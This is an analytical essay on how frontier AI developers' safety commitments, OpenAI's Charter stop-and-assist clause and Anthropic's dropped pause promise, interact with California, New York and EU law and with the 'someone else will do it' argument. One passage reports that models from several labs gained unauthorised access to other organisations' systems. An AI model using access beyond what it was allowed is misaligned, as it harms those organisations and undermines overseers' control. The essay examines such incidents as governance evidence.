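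GovAI's first reaction was rather negative. It worried that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy models that posed unacceptable risks, because doing so would have been publicly embarrassing under the old promise. It also thought that a real pause would have been a credible warning and could have spurred others to act on the collective action problem. This is the best reply to Kaplan, because he takes competitors' conduct as given, and a pause by a leading company might change it. GovAI did not expect a Risk Report to have the same effect, even one in which Anthropic called the risk unacceptably high.

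GovAI became more positive about the policy after studying it. It had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the 2024 footnote had already made the promise to pause conditional. In GovAI's view, Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep the promise and use the footnote, or drop the promise and explain why. GovAI thought that using the footnote would have tempted the company to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't, and preferred the honest withdrawal. But Anthropic could have put more in the promise's place. GovAI suggested minimum spending on safety goals and a rule that the board must approve the deployment of models above a certain level of ability, neither of which depends on competitors.

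Anthropic's defenders also argue that the old policy gave the company a reason not to notice or announce that it had passed a threshold, because passing one could force it to pause. In November 2026, when doing so no longer obliged it to stop, Anthropic declared its most serious threshold met on the basis of a forecast. This fits the defenders' argument, but it also fits a less flattering explanation, that the declaration was easy because it required so little of the company. And in 2025, under the old policy, Anthropic had applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, so burdensome requirements did not always keep the company quiet.

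People who relied on the promise to pause have a different complaint. Anthropic benefited from its reputation for restraint. Amodei wrote in November that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down. He did not list the practices, but the promise to pause is an obvious candidate, and anyone who joined because of it cannot easily reverse that decision. GovAI says Anthropic gave the impression that the promise was binding and failed to correct it. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic had always warned it might revise its commitments. That reply is weakest for people who made their decisions in the policy's first year, before the 2024 footnote.

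Among other complaints, Calvin charged that version 3.0 "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop". Amodei replied publicly by citing decisions that had lost the company money or goodwill, including delaying its Mythos model, aggressively filtering biological information, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepted that the losses were substantial, though he thought other considerations had forced Anthropic to act in several cases. These decisions are decent evidence that Anthropic sometimes holds back without a rule. They cannot show that it would do so when a rival was close behind and it had much more to lose, which is the situation the old promise was meant to cover.

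Amodei has since made a promise that sounds like a replacement for the old one. In his November essay he called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The old promise applied whenever safeguards for a particular model were not ready, even if the company was sure that they would be in six months, whereas the new one applies only if Anthropic's leaders give up a belief on which they founded the company. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz saw no explanation of why Amodei expected to notice if he were wrong, and then to stop. A written rule with tests and dates gives employees and outsiders specific terms to cite, even if, as Amodei might reply, a company that cannot recognise danger will not notice that it has crossed a threshold.

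GovAI also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, but there was little sign of this in the following months. Google DeepMind raised its recommended security for misuse risks in April 2026, and OpenAI left its 2025 framework in place.

GovAI argued that if collective action is the real problem, then by its own logic Anthropic must push harder for regulation. The company has since been more active, with mixed results. Mowshowitz judged that an Anthropic draft bill leaked in the autumn would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill. In his November essay, Amodei proposed federal legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems improve themselves, and wrote that any federal bill should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

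## Whether the Charter's promise ever fell due, 2023–2026

Anthropic decides for itself whether its competitors' conduct obliges it to do more, and OpenAI has had the same freedom under its Charter since 2018. OpenAI does not appear to have ever announced whether the stop-and-assist clause applied. But its board discussed a merger with Anthropic in 2023, two state attorneys general made the Charter a condition of OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, and by 2026 the company faced the claim that the clause already applied.

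### The approach to Anthropic, November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the board had asked Amodei to replace him and had raised the idea of merging the two companies. Amodei, who had left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, turned down both proposals. Altman returned the same week.

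Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, described the talks in an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit. He did not know which side made first contact. He testified that the directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders, that the merger would have put those leaders in charge of OpenAI, and that the idea lapsed after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. He said he had been very unhappy about the idea, but the other directors were much more supportive.

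No participant appears to have publicly cited the Charter as the reason for approaching Anthropic. The board's quarrel was with Altman, and Fortune (2026) reports that former directors testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that Altman had misled them. The proposed merger looks like an attempt to find new leadership quickly. The clause's conditions were not met either. Most people in the field thought OpenAI's GPT-4 was the strongest model available, so Anthropic could hardly have come close to AGI "before we do", as the clause requires.

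The Charter may still have influenced the directors' thinking. According to Sutskever, executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would go against its mission. Helen Toner, then a director, replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Her reply is easier to understand alongside the Charter, in which OpenAI wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled "if our work aids others to achieve this outcome", though letting a company collapse is not the same as aiding others.

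The episode also exposed two obstacles to keeping the promise: the other project can refuse, as Amodei did, and the staff can leave. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. If a board decided to stop competing, the employees it meant to lend to a careful rival might join a different competitor instead.

### What the attorneys general kept

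OpenAI's December 2024 proposal to free its business from nonprofit control did not mention the Charter. Not For Private Gain, the group behind an April 2025 open letter, concluded in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the new company would by default have dropped the stop-and-assist commitment. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected to the original plan, and OpenAI completed a different one on 28 October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, under a nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation.

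The attorneys general of Delaware and California both secured commitments about the Charter. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists conditions for not objecting, including that the new public benefit corporation (PBC) would use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company will publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". A lawyer in the Delaware office told the *Financial Times* that the Charter was one of the key concessions they had obtained.

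The two commitments are firmer than anything OpenAI had given the public before. A San Francisco court would hear any dispute over the California agreement, and neither side can end it alone. But a failure to publish the Charter would be much easier to prove than a failure to use its principles. The California agreement also refers to the Charter "as published at" a particular web address, which could mean the text as it stood in October 2025 or whatever OpenAI puts there later. If it means the later text, OpenAI could remove the clause and still comply.

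OpenAI must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or to a change in the company's mission. This requirement doesn't cover edits to the Charter, so OpenAI would not have to notify California before deleting the promise, though it might have to before merging into another project, which would be the strongest way to keep it. OpenAI must also give Delaware advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which may or may not include such an edit.

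Not For Private Gain welcomed the concession but pointed out that the clause would bind the company legally only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't. The group has a better argument based on the mission, which is in the certificate. It thinks the Charter shows what the mission means, and that in some circumstances the mission might require OpenAI not to compete. The best evidence for this reading is Brockman's statement, quoted in the group's *An Open Letter*, that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". On this view, an attorney general could cite the clause in a dispute about whether directors had served the mission, without having to enforce the clause itself.

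This would matter most if a decision to stop competing counted as a "safety and security" matter, because on those matters the company's directors may consider only the mission. On other matters they can also weigh shareholders' interests. OpenAI put the clause under the heading "Long-term safety", which supports that reading, but it has not said publicly how it interprets "safety and security" in the agreements.

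The restructuring also made the promise harder to keep. Under the 2019 arrangement, investors had accepted capped returns and signed agreements putting the Charter first, but they now hold ordinary shares. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the Foundation's stake at 26%, Microsoft's at roughly 27%, and that of employees and other investors at 47%. According to Not For Private Gain, a two-thirds shareholder vote can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes follow those stakes, the other shareholders hold 74% and could remove directors without the Foundation, but only with about nine-tenths of those votes. The Foundation would then choose the replacements.

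The Foundation has money at stake too. It will receive more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and Not For Private Gain worries that this rewards speed where caution might serve the public better. A nonprofit board that voted to stop competing would give up much of its own endowment. In September 2026 every member of the nonprofit's board except Zico Kolter also sat on the company's board.

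### The principles of April 2026

Six months after the restructuring, Altman set out five principles for OpenAI in *Our principles* (2026): democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He did not mention the Charter or promise to stop competing. Desmarais compared the two documents for Euronews in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* (2026) and reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

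The nearest thing to the old clause is under "resilience". Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This is broader than the clause in one respect, because OpenAI could collaborate with several competitors, none of which would have to be ahead of it. But OpenAI would remain a competitor throughout. Altman's statement is also a forecast, whereas in 2018 OpenAI wrote "we commit".

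There is a principled case for dropping the clause, though OpenAI has not made it. Altman's first principle is to resist the consolidation of power in the hands of a few, and he wrote that he wanted truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible. If OpenAI gave its staff and computing power to the leading project, it would help create the concentration he warned against. In 2018 OpenAI worried more about a race between projects than about a single winner, provided the winner was careful and shared its values. It could reasonably change its mind about which is worse. But Altman promised in *Our principles* to be transparent about "when, how, and why" OpenAI's operating principles change, and he did not explain this change.

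The Charter was still on OpenAI's website, with the clause intact, on 24 June 2026. According to Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, its text had not changed since at least March 2019. In September, *Not For Private Gain* still treated the promise as one OpenAI had made and could be asked about.

OpenAI has also not clearly said whether the Charter or its five newer principles govern. Machine Herald's *OpenAI Replaces Its 2018 Charter Tone With Five Looser Principles* (2026) claims the company has said that the new principles do not replace the Charter, but the article was written automatically and cites no statement, so it is not good evidence. OpenAI's own publications suggest the opposite. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) wrote that five core principles guide its work and left out the Charter. OpenAI's *Our approach to public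 policy*, as it stood in early September, also presents the five principles as a guide to how the company builds AI.

OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general name the Charter, and the company could not have released itself from them by publishing a second list of principles. Most likely, the Charter still stands as a commitment to two states while OpenAI works from the newer document. The two lists are compatible on most subjects, but they conflict on whether to stop competing with another project, so OpenAI would have to choose between them if the Charter's trigger were met.

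### How close is AGI?

In 2026 the news aggregator daily.dev carried a blog post titled *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race*. The claim holds only if AGI is close, a rival is closer to it than OpenAI, and that rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious.

OpenAI's leaders have supplied some of the evidence for the first. In January 2025, Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI". That claim is about method and gives no date, and he has reason to sound confident because his company needs to raise enormous sums. He gave no estimate in *Our principles*.

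OpenAI has also used more than one test for AGI. According to documents that The Information reported in December 2024, its contract with Microsoft treated AGI as reached when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors. From October 2025, an independent expert panel had to verify any OpenAI declaration that it had reached AGI. Willison concluded that this arrangement ended on 27 April 2026, when the companies made their remaining payments independent of OpenAI's technical progress. The panel would not have helped determine whether the Charter's clause applied, because it could review only OpenAI's own declarations, and the clause concerns a rival that has not yet reached AGI.

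The strongest evidence from a rival is Anthropic's declaration that it had met its threshold for automated research, though the company relied partly on what it expected of future models. If AI is doubling the pace of progress, the next two years may bring four years' progress at the old rate, and a forecast based on past trends would underestimate it. But the Charter's test concerns "most economically valuable work", not the speed of AI research.

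### Is a rival closer than OpenAI?

A forecast that AGI is two years away does not by itself trigger the clause. Suppose there is a 70% chance that some developer will build AGI within two years, and a 40% chance that Anthropic would be first if so. Anthropic's chance of building it first in that time is then 0.7 × 0.4, or 28%. To raise that above 50%, Anthropic's 40% chance of being first would have to rise above 71%, far more than the chance of all other developers combined.

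OpenAI's typical trigger, a "better-than-even chance of success", can also be read more weakly, to include a project that succeeds a few months after another. If the leading developers are close together, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google might each have only a 28% chance of being first but a 60% chance of having AGI within two years. Several projects would then meet the trigger at once, and whether the promise fell due would depend on the words "before we do".

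Model rankings are poor evidence on this point. They compare released products, which reveal little about what each company has in training, and they change with new releases. In 2026 Anthropic met its own threshold for automated research, while OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity. Each company measured a different ability against its own definition, and neither result shows who will build AGI first. The results do suggest that both companies are at the frontier, which is when "before we do" is hardest to apply.

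OpenAI knows more than outsiders about one side of this comparison because it can see its own unreleased models. It could say, for example, that it expects to build AGI before any rival does. That would be an ordinary claim to make to investors. It would also be a reason to think the clause does not apply, and critics could test it against later events.

### Is any rival value-aligned?

Anthropic is the obvious candidate for the Charter's value-aligned project. Altman wrote to Musk in 2015 that he hoped Google would not be first, so OpenAI would have to abandon its founders' view to call Google value-aligned now.

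The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic do not speak as if they share values. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Amodei had called OpenAI's messaging "mendacious" and "safety theater", and that Altman had accused Anthropic of "doublespeak" and called one of its advertising campaigns clearly dishonest. Desmarais recounts that Anthropic refused to give the Trump administration unrestricted military use of its models, and that OpenAI then signed its own agreement with the Department of War. The refusal might count against Anthropic's values for someone who thinks democratic governments should control such decisions, but in their favour for someone who fears military AI.

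But mutual dislike is weak evidence, because the Charter's phrase concerns a project's aims and conduct, and rivals for the same customers have reasons to disparage each other. If Reuters' report was right, OpenAI's board once offered Amodei the job of running OpenAI, and it is hard to see why directors would have done so if they thought his values were unacceptable. That board has since changed, and OpenAI under Altman may not share its view.

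OpenAI now has a weaker case than it once did for arguing that Anthropic's financial interests disqualify it. Brockman's 2019 account of value alignment required that the benefits of AGI not be locked up in one company. OpenAI could say that Anthropic fails this test because it has investors and is preparing to sell shares to the public. But OpenAI removed its own caps on investors' profits in 2025, so it would be holding Anthropic to a standard that OpenAI itself no longer meets.

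Anthropic's early safety framework and its precautions with Claude Opus 4 count in its favour. But it dropped its general promise to pause, and Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that its models, like Meta's, gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The same report calls OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face arguably the most serious of these incidents. OpenAI did not require a rival to be flawless, or even to be more careful than OpenAI, and it would struggle to call Anthropic careless without inviting comparison with its own record.

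### The two cases

The best case that the trigger has been met starts from the purpose of the clause. OpenAI wrote it because it feared a late race "without time for adequate safety precautions", and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were building models too dangerous for their existing safeguards. Anthropic is as careful as any leading developer and says that AI is now speeding up its own research. Brockman's explanation of the promise requires only that the other project be further ahead, and Anthropic may be. OpenAI chose the words "comes close" and suggested even odds as a threshold, so it cannot demand near certainty. If it waits until a rival's success is obvious, it will be too late to calm the race.

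OpenAI can accept almost all of this and still deny that the clause applies. AGI as OpenAI defines it may be more than two years away, and automating a company's research is not the same as automating most of the economy. Nobody has shown that Anthropic has a better-than-even chance of reaching AGI first, and if the two companies are level, neither is close "before" the other. OpenAI could add that if it withdrew, Google, xAI and others would still be in the race, so Anthropic would still have reason to hurry.

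The case that the promise has not fallen due is stronger on the wording, mainly because of "before we do". Concluding that OpenAI is already breaking its promise requires reading those words loosely or crediting Anthropic with a lead that no public evidence establishes. The last objection is weaker, since OpenAI made no exception for a race with several competitors. The evidence is close enough that a company taking the promise seriously would regularly estimate its rivals' chances and could explain how it did so.

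OpenAI does not appear to have answered the claim or published any such estimate. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain asked it to disclose how it would put the clause into practice. The group asked again in September 2026, urging OpenAI to say in its first annual report on its mission whether it "remains committed" to the promise and what it had done to prepare. California's agreement with OpenAI requires such a report at least once a year, but the report does not have to mention the clause.

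## How Californian and European law treat these clauses

California's agreement with OpenAI binds only that company, but the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, covers every large developer. The governor signed it in September 2025, a month before the restructuring went through, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers must now follow the safety frameworks they publish under the law, so the state can enforce what used to be voluntary promises. But developers still write the frameworks themselves, and if one includes an exception that applies when rivals are careless, a developer that uses the exception is still following its framework. The European Union's rules leave less room for this because they also restrict the risk a company may accept.

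### What SB 53 requires

The main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), these companies must:

- write a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish it prominently on their websites, and comply with it;
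- publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification;
- summarise, when they release a new model, their assessments of its catastrophic risk and the other steps they took under the framework;
- make no materially false or misleading statement about their compliance with the framework, though there is an exception for reasonable statements in good faith.

A violation can cost up to $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. The maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered, so dropping an expensive safeguard could save more than the penalty.

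The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it sets capability thresholds and what safeguards it applies. The California Legislature did not set a maximum level of risk or a minimum safeguard.

### A developer uses its relaxation clause

Suppose a developer's framework under SB 53 contains a relaxation clause with the same conditions as OpenAI's from April 2025. The developer sells a model that could help novices make a biological weapon. Its framework requires identity checks on customers and a filter that blocks dangerous answers. On 1 March a rival releases an equally capable model with neither safeguard. On 10 March the developer stops checking identities.

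If the developer has met every condition, it has probably complied with the law, because its framework allowed what it did. Since the framework's text is the same, the developer has not obviously changed it and may not have to publish a justification within 30 days. But the attorney general could argue that a framework that required two safeguards in February and one in March has changed materially, so a cautious developer would publish its reasons anyway.

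A developer that skips a condition is in breach. When OpenAI wrote its clause, readers had to trust it to announce any lowering of safeguards. In a framework under SB 53, failing to announce the change would itself be a violation. The change would also be harder to hide, because a developer may not silence or punish staff who work on the most serious risks for reporting a violation to the attorney general when they have reasonable cause to suspect one. The vaguer conditions would be much harder to enforce. To show that dropping the identity checks had "meaningfully" raised the overall risk, the state would have to prevail in a dispute among experts about a kind of attack that may never have happened.

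If the framework has no relaxation clause, dropping the checks would be a breach unless the developer amended the framework. It could do that on 10 March and would have until 9 April to publish the new version with a justification. In the meantime, customers could be reading a framework that the developer no longer follows, although the developer would risk a separate violation if it told them it was still following the published text. The act doesn't define an adequate justification, so "a rival released the same thing without checks" might be enough. The developer may also redact trade secrets and security details, as long as it describes what it has removed and why.

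A relaxation clause therefore gives a developer little benefit under SB 53. The developer may avoid having to amend its framework and publish an explanation, but it takes on conditions that the state can enforce. A company that cared only about its legal exposure would do better to leave the clause out and amend its framework when a rival gave it a reason to.

### Rivals' models and the definition of catastrophic risk

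SB 53 blocks one use of the replacement argument. A framework has to address the risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident such as a weapons attack. The definition of this risk excludes information that people can already get in similar form, but only from "a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data. A developer can therefore point to a textbook to argue that its model's answers add no danger, but not to a competitor's chatbot. Anthropic made the same distinction in 2023 and had removed its warning about it by 2025.

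The words "materially contribute" can also apply to a model when the attacker had another one available, unlike the test in Anthropic's 2023 definition. Similarly, several employers who exposed a worker to asbestos can each be liable for the same illness.

The definition has gaps, however. A specialised biology model trained on narrow data may not count as a foundation model, so a developer might be able to cite it as an outside source. If someone posts a rival model's dangerous answers on a website, it is unclear whether the source is the website or the model. More importantly, the definition only settles which risks a developer must address. The developer can still write in its framework that it will accept more of those risks when rivals are careless.

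### New York

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, leads to the same result. The law firm Davis Polk reports that large developers will have to write, publish and comply with a framework, and justify material changes to it. The bill text published by the New York State Senate excludes publicly accessible information in the same words as California's law, so a rival's chatbot doesn't count there either.

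New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation will cost at most $1 million, and later ones at most $3 million. A developer that repeatedly broke the conditions of its own clause would still face a higher maximum penalty than in California.

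Another New York bill would change the outcome for the developer that dropped its identity checks. It would have a state office set minimum standards for frameworks to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". A developer could not use a relaxation clause to go below those standards, whatever its rivals did. Legilist's *S 10456* (2026) lists the bill as in committee in May.

### The European Code of Practice

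Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. The Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

A provider that follows the Code may go on developing, selling or using a model only if it has judged the systemic risks "stemming from the model" to be acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as adding safeguards or restricting or withdrawing the model, and then reassess it. The provider sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but for the main risks they must include measurable tiers of capability. It must also leave a safety margin and justify how the criteria keep the risk acceptable.

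No provision of the Code lets a provider accept a risk because another company's model already poses it. The Code is therefore close to the promise Anthropic gave up in February 2026, to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. When the Code appeared, Anthropic had welcomed its mandatory frameworks as building on its own Responsible Scaling Policy.

The Code still leaves a provider some room to cite rivals' models. The provider may study the abilities of other models on the market, and it must consider the information it gathers when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The Code's description of weapons risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers but sets no date for comparison. If a rival's model had already lowered those barriers, a provider could claim that its own lowered them no further.

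That reading is strained. The risk "stemming from" a model most naturally means the absolute risk it poses, and Samwald and colleagues ask signatories to interpret every measure with the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk in mind. A provider can probably consider rivals' models when estimating the risk, but it still has to keep the risk acceptable.

Under the Code, a provider must give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification for accepting the risk at release, even if it sends the rest of its report up to 15 business days later. It may redact only what national security law requires. A provider that followed the Code and reported honestly could still hide a comparison with rivals from the public, but not from the AI Office.

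### Where the Code does depend on other models

The Code has one explicit exception based on other companies' models. A provider need not meet the Code's security requirements for a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of a model that anyone can download. The replacement argument is strongest here, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one available for free. The exception is narrower than Google DeepMind's provision on security. However, the Code does not specify how to compare capabilities, and a model that is inferior overall might still be better at biology.

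The Code's provision on "similarly safe or safer models" lets a provider do less testing and reporting on a new model if it resembles a "safe reference model", whereas a relaxation clause is triggered by a rival's unsafe model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have passed a full assessment that the AI Office has received. The provider must know the reference model's design and safeguards well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must not create a materially different way for harm to occur.

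A careless rival's dangerous model fails this test because there are good grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A careful rival's model would rarely qualify, since the provider would need information that competitors keep secret, so the reference model will usually be the provider's own earlier model. Having a reference model excuses the provider only from certain steps, such as outside evaluations, six-monthly updates and published summaries, and the provider must still keep the risk acceptable. If the reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

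A provider's obligations can also increase because of what other companies do. Its framework must be "state of the art", which Samwald and colleagues define as going beyond best practice. They define best practice as the methods that providers of such models accept as best. When one company develops a better safeguard, others may have to adopt it. This works rather like a matching clause, but unlike the one in Anthropic's policy, it applies even if some serious competitors are not careful.

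Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on these providers. It can ask them to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, a much stronger incentive to comply than California's $1 million penalty.

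### Which documents contain the clauses

OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a separate document for regulators and kept their clauses about rivals in their own policies.

| Document | Purpose | Clauses about rivals |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Its framework under SB 53, and a public summary of its framework under the EU Code | None |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | OpenAI's own policy | Relaxation clause |
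| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework (published before SB 53 took effect) | SB 53 and other legal requirements | None mentioned in Anthropic's announcement |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (since February 2026) | Voluntary policy | Lead condition, matching clause and general upleveling |

OpenAI's legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, limits how the company can use its relaxation clause. The clause's limit on overall risk covers only harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the framework covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A change to OpenAI's safeguards could therefore satisfy the clause but violate the framework if it left an unacceptable risk of an attack that killed a few hundred people.

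But OpenAI decides what is acceptable under both documents. It also applies the legal document to models it has released and only in some cases to models it uses internally, so that document might not constrain it much if it relied on the clause to keep developing a dangerous model before release.

Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic wrote that its scaling policy would remain voluntary and might go beyond or differ from legal requirements. It praised the law for ensuring that developers' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" as competition intensified. Two months later it publicly dropped its promise to pause and explained why at length. Even if the scaling policy had been the framework the law requires, SB 53 would have required little more than disclosing and explaining the change.

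Keeping the two documents apart also makes Anthropic's stronger promises harder for the state to enforce. If Anthropic had a clear lead and ignored its duty to delay, the attorney general could probably not penalise it for breaking its framework. But SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them, so Anthropic would risk violating the law by claiming to have matched a competitor's safeguards when it knew that it hadn't.

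### What no one has decided

No court or regulator appears to have ruled on a rival-conditioned clause. In California, it is unsettled whether a voluntary policy can be part of a developer's legal framework. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework and the Responsible Scaling Policy fit that definition well. OpenAI has also written that its two frameworks "together describe" its practices. The attorney general could argue that a developer with both a voluntary policy and a framework published under the act has one framework in two documents. The developers have the better argument, which is that they must comply only with the framework they publish under the act, and that penalties for breaking voluntary promises would discourage companies from making any. If the attorney general won, the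 state could enforce Anthropic's duties to delay, but OpenAI's relaxation clause would also become part of the framework it had to follow.

A court would also have to decide how much to defer to a developer's judgment that a rival's safeguards are weaker or that the extra risk is small. Congress could make these questions irrelevant by passing a law that preempts SB 53. The European Commission has not said publicly whether a provider may measure the risk "stemming from" its model against a world in which a rival has already released one just as dangerous.

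## Do conditional promises concede the replacement argument or answer it?

California lets a developer write an exception for careless rivals into its safety framework, while the European Code leaves little room for one. Whether such an exception is reasonable depends on how often the replacement argument is right and whether a conditional promise can change what a rival does.

### How much of the risk comes back

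Suppose a developer withholds some work, such as the release of a dangerous model, that would have added one unit of risk. A rival then does a fraction *r* of that work, and does it *k* times as dangerously. The rival adds *rk* units of risk, so the developer's restraint reduces risk by 1 − *rk* units.

If the rival replaces all the withheld work and is equally careful, *r* and *k* are both 1 and restraint doesn't change the risk. This is the mildest version of the replacement argument. If the rival is twice as dangerous (*k* = 2) and replaces 40% of the work, restraint cuts the risk by 0.2 of a unit. If it replaces 60%, restraint raises the risk by 0.2. The break-even point is *r* = 1/*k*, so a developer that thinks its rivals are twice as dangerous still has to show that they would replace more than half of what it withholds to justify going ahead on this argument. Nobody can estimate *r*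 well enough to tell 40% from 60%.

A late replacement lowers *r*. Suppose the withheld model would have been dangerous for 24 months, until defences improved, and a rival releases an equivalent after six. The rival's model is then available for 18 of the 24 months, so *r* is 0.75. Restraint still removes a quarter of the risk if the rival is equally careful, and it increases the risk only if the rival's release is more than a third more dangerous than the withheld one would have been.

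*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) makes a similar point to mathematicians whose employers want them to do harmful work. It answers "if you don't do it, someone else will" by saying that someone else only might, and that the replacement may be hard to find, slow to start or less able. It adds that the saying is logically equivalent to "if no one else does it, you will", which few people would accept about building a nuclear bomb.

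This equivalence puts conditional promises in tension with the replacement argument, because a developer that promises to hold back if every rival does is denying that it would go ahead when no one else will. It can believe both the argument and its own promise only if it is sure that some rival will go ahead. But then it expects never to have to hold back, because the rivals will not meet the condition. The promise therefore constrains the developer only to the extent that it doubts the argument.

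### Attacks and accidents

The effect of restraint also depends on how the labs' risks combine. Suppose a careless lab has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careful lab has a 0.2% chance. If the danger is a deliberate attack, and attackers always choose the least protected model, the total risk is 2% a year whether the careful lab keeps its safeguards or lowers them to the other lab's level.

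The replacement argument is strong in this case, and it gets stronger as more developers join. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome. It cites a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But few of those programmes could have trained a frontier model, and a weak model with no safeguards does not replace a strong one.

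If the danger is an accident inside a lab, such as losing control of a system, each lab adds to the total risk. If a careless lab has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careful lab has a 0.2% chance, the chance of a catastrophe from either is 1 − (0.98 × 0.998), or 2.2%. With two careless labs, it is 1 − 0.98², or 4.0%. The careful lab's restraint removes nearly half of the total risk, even though its rival has done nothing.

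The rival's conduct also makes almost no difference to how much risk loosening would add. If both labs were careful, the total risk would be 0.4%, and one lab becoming careless would raise it to 2.2%, an increase of 1.8 points. If the other lab were already careless, the total would rise from 2.2% to 4.0%, which is also 1.8 points. A clause that relaxes accident precautions because of a rival's conduct therefore depends on a condition that has almost no effect on the harm the relaxation would add.

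### Glover on acts that make no difference

The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, treated "if I don't do it, someone else will" as one of several arguments that a single person's act is too insignificant to matter. He expected most people not to take it very seriously when they thought about particular cases. But he thought anyone who judges decisions wholly or mainly by their consequences would find it very hard to dispute.

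Glover's best-known example is about a related argument, that each person's contribution is too small to count. A hundred bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's bowl of a hundred baked beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No bandit now does any villager a noticeable harm, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that when many small acts together do a harm, each person is responsible for a share of it, which he called the principle of divisibility.

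The principle fits AI accidents well, because every careless lab adds to the total, even if its addition looks small beside everyone else's. It is a weaker answer to full replacement, because a developer adds no harm if attackers would simply have used another company's model instead.

*Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), a set of Pomona College course notes, objects that Glover assumes only the difference an act makes to others matters, whereas someone who cares about fairness thinks acting unfairly is bad whether or not it burdens anyone. On this view, a developer that benefits from its rivals' caution while dropping its own does wrong even if the total risk hardly changes. But fairness does not clearly require a developer to be the only careful one. It fits a conditional promise better than an unconditional one, since it requires people to do their part when others do theirs.

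Restraint may also have side effects that the formula leaves out. Glover thought acts of moral independence help create a climate in which people feel less pressure to conform. If one developer's refusal makes the next refusal easier, *r* falls over time, and the first refusal achieved more than it seemed to.

He also worried that people would use specious versions of the argument to excuse terrible behaviour. According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), he considered whether the idea should stay "esoteric", known only to a few. AI developers have instead published the argument in their safety frameworks, where any competitor can borrow it, though outsiders can at least object to bad uses of it.

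### A promise in two games

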